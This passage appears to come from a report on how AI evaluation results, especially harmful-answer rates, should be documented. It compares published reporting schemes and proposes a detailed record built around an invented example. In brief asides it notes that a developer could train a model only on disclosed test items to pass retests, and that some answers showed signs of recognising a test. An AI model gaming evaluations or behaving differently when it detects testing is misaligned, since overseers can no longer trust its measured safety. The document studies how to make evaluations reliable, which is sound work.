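Auditors could state the configuration their findings apply to, the last date they confirmed it, and the events that would end the audit's validity early, such as a change outside the agreed plan or a serious incident. An expiry date alone would be less useful because it has the same weakness as a testing schedule.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits of leading AI companies, ranging from audits of particular systems over a limited time to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. At the lowest level, an audit supports a claim only about the period the auditor examined, so anyone who relies on it later has to assume that nothing material has changed. Continuous verification replaces that assumption with evidence, but it requires ongoing access to the company's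 systems, which few companies will grant readily.

Their audits cover a company's safety and security practices as well as its systems, and findings about practices can stay valid longer. A measured harmful-answer rate may be out of date after the next filter change, while a finding that the company tests every filter change under an agreed plan, and rolls back those that fail, can remain true through many changes. For a service that changes every week, the finding about testing may be more useful to a bank or a regulator than the measured rate.

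Practices can also lapse, so auditors have to sample what the company did. When Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for contractors for 11 months, an auditor who visited once a year and checked only the current settings could have missed the entire lapse.

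## What an evaluation result should document

An auditor, a bank or a regulator can judge whether a change to the system matters only if the original evaluator recorded which system they tested and how they tested it. Several organisations have proposed lists of what such a record should contain, and an evaluator could assemble most of a good record from those lists.

### What the published schemes ask for

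In the United States, NIST AI 800-2 is a draft set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST invited comments on it until March 31, 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and there was no sign of a final version by early December. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft advises evaluators to document test settings, quantify uncertainty, share details and data, and qualify their claims. The draft also warns that the format of prompts or the test environment may shift results in ways that statistical analysis does not capture.

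The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on this draft and covers third-party testing in more detail. It recommends that evaluators number versions of a test the way programmers number versions of software. Going from 1.0.0 to 2.0.0 indicates a significant design change, while going from 1.0.0 to 1.0.1 indicates only a bug fix, so readers can tell whether two rates come from the same test.

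*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian AI Safety Institute published by the AAIMES Network, applies to all kinds of evaluations. It recommends that evaluators share at least the evaluation's purpose and method, the model or system tested and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the result, and any conflicts of interest.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for how the reports developers publish with their models should describe benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A report gets half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for adding further details. For the model version, the minimum is to state whether any tested version was identical to the released one, and whether it had the full set of safeguards. A developer that tested only an earlier version has to estimate the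 difference in capability between that version and the released one to get the full point.

Two other schemes work together and come with a database. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) defines a common file format for results and provides software that converts the logs of popular testing tools into it. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel et al., 2026) combines these files with descriptions of benchmarks and models, and shows readers which information is missing. It also identifies benchmarks more precisely, because a benchmark's name can be as vague as a model's. For example, the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH" becomes a claim about accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 benchmark within Artificial Analysis's collection.

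The table compares five of these schemes, with Evaluation Cards and Every Eval Ever sharing a column. It leaves out NIST's draft, which may still change. All the schemes are voluntary, so "required" means only that the item belongs to a scheme's stated minimum. "Recommended" means the scheme includes the item outside that minimum, such as in an optional field. "Absent" means the scheme doesn't list the item specifically, though a general request for relevant settings might cover it.

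| Item | Network's guide | Canadian post | STREAM | Evaluation Cards and Every Eval Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Recommended | Required | Required | Recommended, within the model's name |
| Provider and access route | Recommended | Absent | Absent | Recommended |
| System prompt | Recommended, as a prompt template | Required | Required, as a short description of the prompting | Recommended, as a prompt template |
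| Filters | Recommended (on or off) | Absent | Required | Absent from the list of setup items |
| Sampling settings | Recommended | Required | Recommended | Recommended |
| Judge version | Recommended, within the scoring settings | Required | Required, but only the base model | Recommended |
| Date of the test | Recommended, as log metadata | Absent | Absent | Recommended |
| Uncertainty | Recommended | Required | Required | Recommended |
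| Conditions of validity | Absent | Limits on generalising | What would falsify the conclusions | Whether the model or benchmark is out of date |

The row on system prompts is weaker than it looks because only the Canadian post mentions them. The others call for a description of how the evaluator prompted the model, which an evaluator can give in full without mentioning the hidden instructions that the provider adds.

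Existing schemes cover the last row least well. STREAM calls for a statement of what evidence would overturn a developer's conclusions, and the Canadian post calls for a statement of where a result may not generalise. No scheme calls for evaluators to list the changes after which a reader should stop relying on the result.

These schemes also weren't written mainly for tests like the one with 1,000 harmful requests. The network's guide excludes refusal tests and tests of a model's propensities, and STREAM excludes testers' attempts to break safeguards. This probably explains why filters get so little attention outside STREAM. A report of a harmful-answer rate needs to describe the filters, although a report on mathematical ability can usually omit them.

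### How complete reporting is in practice

Evaluators report far less than any of these lists ask for. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues used software to examine about 102,000 results that 30 organisations had contributed, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The software matched variant spellings of each name and grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. It then checked each combination for a few fields that anyone repeating the test would need. For ordinary benchmarks, these were only the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. For tests of agents, they also included the testing tool, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

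Of these combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one field, 95.6% lacked the maximum length, and 93.9% lacked the temperature. No agent test reported the plan or the limits. Both the developer and an outsider had published results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. In those results, the developers reported none of the basic fields, and the outsiders reported 16.6% of them on average.

Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues also checked a longer list of 28 fields, including a benchmark's goals and known limitations. The median benchmark had 10.7% of these fields filled in. Nobody had filled in the field for whether a model or benchmark is still current.

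The platform that served the model is missing even more often than the temperature. In the larger Every Eval Ever database, 98% of entries omit it or mark it as unknown, according to Batzner and colleagues. A few very large sources dominate that figure, which falls to 73% if each of the 31 reporting formats counts equally.

These percentages cover only what reached the databases in machine-readable form. An evaluator may have given the temperature only in a paper's appendix, so actual reporting is probably somewhat better. But the two-field check was also lenient. An evaluator who published the 1.2% rate with a temperature and a length limit would have passed it without mentioning filters or the system prompt.

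In a more recent count on the project's website, Evaluation Cards' *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, 78% of 134,652 combinations lack at least one setup item. The website uses a different list of items, so the lower figure is not evidence of progress.

Missing details can account for large differences in scores. Evaluators have reported both 63.7 and 48.8 for the model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, because they used different testing software. Batzner and colleagues reran published tests of three models and compared the answers one by one. On one benchmark, the official answers from Pythia, an open model, were empty and had scored zero, while the new run produced real answers with low scores. The researchers could see this problem because the individual answers had been stored, but they caution that evaluators cannot always identify the cause from a record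 without serving details.

Developers' own safety reports contain more, but they are uneven. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used STREAM to assess the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by at least one report, so the companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. No report fully described how testers drew out the model's abilities, or stated concretely what would falsify its conclusions.

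An evaluation result should document the exact form of the test, because the form can change how models compare. OpenAI reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and the older o1 on a virology test in which the model picks one answer. SecureBio, which made the test, later recommended a harder form in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that form, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had named the format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, but a reader who knew only the test's name and the scores would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

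### A record in five groups

The published lists cover most of what a reader of the 1.2% figure needs. Metrology adds a stricter definition of the quantity measured, error rates for the judge, and evidence about the period after the test. A record with five groups of fields can combine both sets of items.

An evaluation result should first define the measurand, the quantity being measured, so that only one value is correct. "Harmful-answer rate" is too vague because evaluators can choose different denominators. In the invented service with two filters, 12 of 1,000 requests got a harmful answer, a rate of 1.2%. If the evaluator leaves out the 600 requests that the input filter blocked, the rate is 12 in 400, or 3.0%. Batzner and colleagues found the same kind of ambiguity in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For Llama-2-7B, one script produced 5.47 and another 8.79 from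 the same underlying calculation, because one divided by the number of tokens and the other by the number of words.

The second group lists every component of the configuration, including any the evaluator knows nothing about. The third describes the test and the judge, including the judge's error rates and the date of the human labels. The fourth gives the result with its uncertainty. The fifth contains evidence that the system has stayed the same, and the conditions under which readers should stop applying the result to the current service.

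The record below shows how an outsider with ordinary API access could document the 12-in-1,000 example. The details are invented. In the last column, "published" means at least one published scheme or proposal includes the item, and "inference" means the item follows from metrology or from the need for a stable reference. "Both" marks a published item with an inferred detail.

| Group | Field | Entry | Basis |
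|---|---|---|---|
| Measurand | Quantity | Share of all requests that get an answer harmful under version 2 of the rubric. A blocked request counts as harmless | Published |
| | Scope | Requests like those on the list, one attempt each, through the API | Published |
| Configuration | Model name | example-2-2026-01-15, which the provider presents as a fixed snapshot | Both |
| | Access | The developer's own API, standard paid account, requests sent from Germany | Both |
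| | System prompt | Evaluator's: none. Provider's: unknown | Published |
| | Filters | Unknown. 31 requests got an identical stock message | Published |
| | Sampling settings | Temperature 1, at most 1,000 tokens. Top-p: unknown default | Published |
| | Serving stack | Unknown | Published |
| | Tools | None | Published |
| Procedure | Test | Version 2.0.0, with 1,000 requests that the evaluator had not used to develop the test | Published |
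| | Evaluator | Independent of the provider | Published |
| | Judge | An open-weight model, with its file hash, prompt and settings | Both |
| | Judge calibration | Caught 180 of 200 harmful answers, mostly from other models, and cleared 995 of 1,000 harmless ones. Labels by three raters, January 2026 | Both |
| | Judge check | The judge rescored the labelled answers on the test day, with the same totals | Inference |
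| Result | Raw count | 12 of 1,000 | Published |
| | Corrected rate | 0.78%, standard uncertainty 0.46 points, 95% interval from 0 to about 1.9% | Both |
| | Left out of the uncertainty | Disagreement between raters. Different judge errors on this model than on others | Inference |
| | Signs of test recognition | Two answers mentioned a possible test | Published |
| Continuity | Date | March 3, 2026, 14:00 to 16:00 UTC | Published |
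| | Baseline | Ten readings of first-token probabilities, taken on the test day | Inference |
| | Last check | April 7, 2026: no change detected in these probabilities. Filters not checked | Inference |
| | End of validity | The provider retires the snapshot or announces a change to its weights, prompt or filters, or a check detects a change | Both |

The field that lists the requests used to develop the test comes from the network's guide, which advises evaluators to keep the final test items separate from those used for tuning. Otherwise, an evaluator could reword requests until the model complied and then count those successes as typical.

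Under the published schemes, evaluators should compare the judge's verdicts with human ones, and McCaslin and colleagues give a full point for an agreement statistic. The recommendation to report separate error rates for harmful and harmless answers is inferred. Separate rates matter because overall agreement can hide the errors that most distort a low rate of harmful answers. If the true rate were 0.78%, a judge that labelled every answer harmless would agree with the human labels on 99.22% of answers while missing every harmful one.

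### What "unknown" tells a reader

The three "unknown" entries for the system prompt, filters and serving stack are among the most useful in the record. An empty filter field could mean the service has no filters, the evaluator forgot to ask, or the evaluator knows but isn't allowed to disclose it. Writing "none", "unknown" or "withheld" separates these cases. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, written by the group behind Evaluation Cards, describes an absent field as "a claim not made". Every Eval Ever likewise records that a setting is missing instead of filling in a likely default.

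Writing "unknown" also helps readers interpret later changes. If the provider announces in May that it has strengthened its input filter, a reader of this record knows that the March test went through whatever filter was in place then, and that nobody outside the company can compare the two filters. If the field were blank, the reader might take 0.78% as the model's rate without any filter and assume that the new filter can only lower it.

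An evaluator who records a detail as "unknown" can often add a relevant observation. The 31 identical stock messages suggest that a filter blocked some requests before the model could answer, although a model can also learn a standard refusal. Whatever the cause, if the same requests produce 200 such messages in a later test, something in the service has probably changed.

### The conditions that end validity

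For the last field, *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) offers a starting list. Evaluators should re-examine the parts of a claim that depend on the model, retrieval index or prompt when that component changes, and the parts affected by a new type of request or a shift in observed failures. They can often keep the rest. For example, the rubric, requests and human labels are still usable after the provider replaces the weights, though the evaluator may have to check the judge on answers from the new model.

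After these events, the result is no longer evidence about the current service, but the measurement itself is unaffected. If an evaluator finds a problem with the measurement, such as raters having misread the rubric, they should correct the record and keep the old version. Every Eval Ever, for example, never changes its entries and records corrections and retractions separately.

An outsider can list only the events they can notice. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* recommends a narrower or conditional claim if the provider neither freezes the system nor explains what has changed. In the example, the narrow claim would cover the service on March 3, and the conditional claim would extend to April 7, assuming the filters stayed the same.

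### What developers can add

Outsiders report most published results on safety benchmarks. In Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues' survey, the developer was the only source for 0.8% of model-benchmark pairs for safety, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks. Outsiders therefore need to be able to complete the record above without the provider's help, even though the provider has most of the missing information.

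| Field | What an outsider can record | What a developer can add |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The name and whether it is a snapshot or an alias | The file's hash, and whether it is the released version |
| System prompt | "Unknown", unless the provider publishes it | The text or its hash |
| Filters | "Unknown", with any stock messages | Versions and thresholds, with results for filters on and off |
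| Serving stack | The provider and region | Software build, numerical precision, hardware and routing rules |
| Continuity | Saved outputs and later comparisons | The log of changes and the share of traffic each one reached |
| End of validity | Announcements and detected changes | The safeguards on which the safety argument depends |

The results with filters on and off are the most valuable addition. STREAM already asks developers to report how major variations in test conditions, such as different levels of safeguards, affected the score, or to say that they ran no such variations. With both rates, a reader can estimate how the 0.78% would change if a filter failed.

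A developer should also tie the record to a particular product. For example, Anthropic's Claude apps and its API use different system prompts, so they need separate configuration fields even if their weights have the same hash. The procedure fields can stay the same for both.

### Confidential prompts and filters

Providers can reasonably object to publishing all this information, because the wording of a filter rule could show attackers how to get around it, and a system prompt may contain commercial secrets. Evaluators also have details to keep secret, since a list of requests that defeat a model's safeguards would help people misuse the model.

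The AAIMES Network post identifies three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the system's developer.

| Information | Public | Government institute or auditor | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 requests | Their number, topics and origin, with a few harmless examples | The full list | The 12 that the judge flagged |
| The provider's system prompt | A hash, or the text if the provider already publishes it | The text | Already has it |
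| The provider's filters | Whether they were on, with a hash of the settings | Versions and thresholds | Already has them |

The developer needs the 12 requests to repair the model, but giving it the other 988 would let it train on the test. If the developer trains the model to refuse only those 12, a retest with the same list could find no harmful answers even though slightly different requests would still produce them. The evaluator should therefore replace the disclosed requests with new ones of the same kind before the next test. The post suggests withholding a large part of any test set, because developers can also generate training material from the part they have seen.

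STREAM has a similar arrangement for details that are too dangerous to publish. A developer can give them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in the report. The report then loses no points for leaving the details out. Readers have to trust the independent party, but they don't have to rely on the developer's word alone.

The secrecy objection is strong against publishing the contents of prompts and filters, but much weaker against identifying which ones were used. An attacker learns little from a statement that output filters were on, or from a salted hash of their settings. Either one still improves the record, because readers can learn from the statement what kind of system the rate describes, and from a new hash that the settings have changed.

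A scheme that publishes only hashes also needs an auditor who can read the hashed material, because a hash cannot show whether a change matters.

### The cost of keeping records

Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have not widely adopted forms and checklists that they have to fill in by hand, partly because these repeat work already done for model reports. A record with more than 20 fields could easily have the same problem.

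Software can fill in many of these details. The program that sends the requests already has the model's name, the settings, the time and the test version, and Every Eval Ever's converters can extract such information from the logs of three common testing tools. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) suggests putting the prompts, scoring rules and settings that define a test on a card for each task, and the tested model, serving details, times and scores in the record of each run. The evaluator in the example would then write most of the procedure group once and reuse it for every model.

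Other entries take only a few sentences. McCaslin and colleagues found this for many of their criteria when they wrote sample answers for all of them. They also supply a three-page template.

Human labels are the expensive part. Calibrating the judge took 1,200 of them, and software can't fill in the calibration field. An evaluator who can't afford the labels should enter "judge not calibrated" and publish the raw count of 12 without a correction. The figure will be less accurate, but readers will know it is uncorrected. An evaluator with a small budget could follow the earlier calculation and label the harmless answers first.

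The network's guide does not specify which items an evaluator with few resources should prioritize. For hosted models, there is a good case for starting with the facts that nobody can recover later: the exact model name in the request, the provider, the date and time, and the complete requests and answers. Evaluators can still calibrate the judge a year after the test if they saved the answers, but they can't collect new answers from a snapshot that has been retired. For the same reason, it is worth saving a few first-token probabilities on the test day, which takes little effort if the API returns them.

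Good records also save money, because researchers can reuse results only as far as the records allow and must otherwise repeat the evaluations. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that repeating the evaluations in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in computing alone.

### Complete records of poor tests

A more serious objection is that a complete record may give readers more confidence in a test than it deserves. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a report can meet every STREAM criterion even if its evaluations are badly flawed, and they warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. A complete record makes such flaws easier to find, provided someone competent reads it.

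The entries can also be false. *Beyond Training* (2026) examines testing services sold by cloud companies, including Amazon and Google, and notes that the integrity of the reports depends on the developer's own reporting. None of the three vendors it covers cryptographically signs its evaluation results. A signature would reveal later tampering but not errors in the original results.

Mistakes are probably more common than lies, as the misconfigured tests at AISI and Anthropic suggest. One remedy is to state how the evaluator knows each entry. In the example, the evaluator saw the stock messages, chose the temperature, and relied on the provider's statement that the snapshot was fixed. A service might accept a temperature setting without applying it, so "requested temperature 1" is a safer entry than "temperature 1".

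A completeness score would make false confidence worse, since evaluators would be tempted to fill in the easiest fields. For a claim about a public product, an "unknown" entry for the filters matters more than a dozen correct entries about sampling. Evaluation Cards calculates the share of fields that a benchmark's documentation fills in, but Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues describe this as a measure of adequacy, not rigour, and attach no grades or pass marks.

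Readers therefore do better to start from the decision they need to make and look up the fields relevant to it. The bank that wants a customer-service chatbot, for example, would first check the entries for tools and the system prompt.
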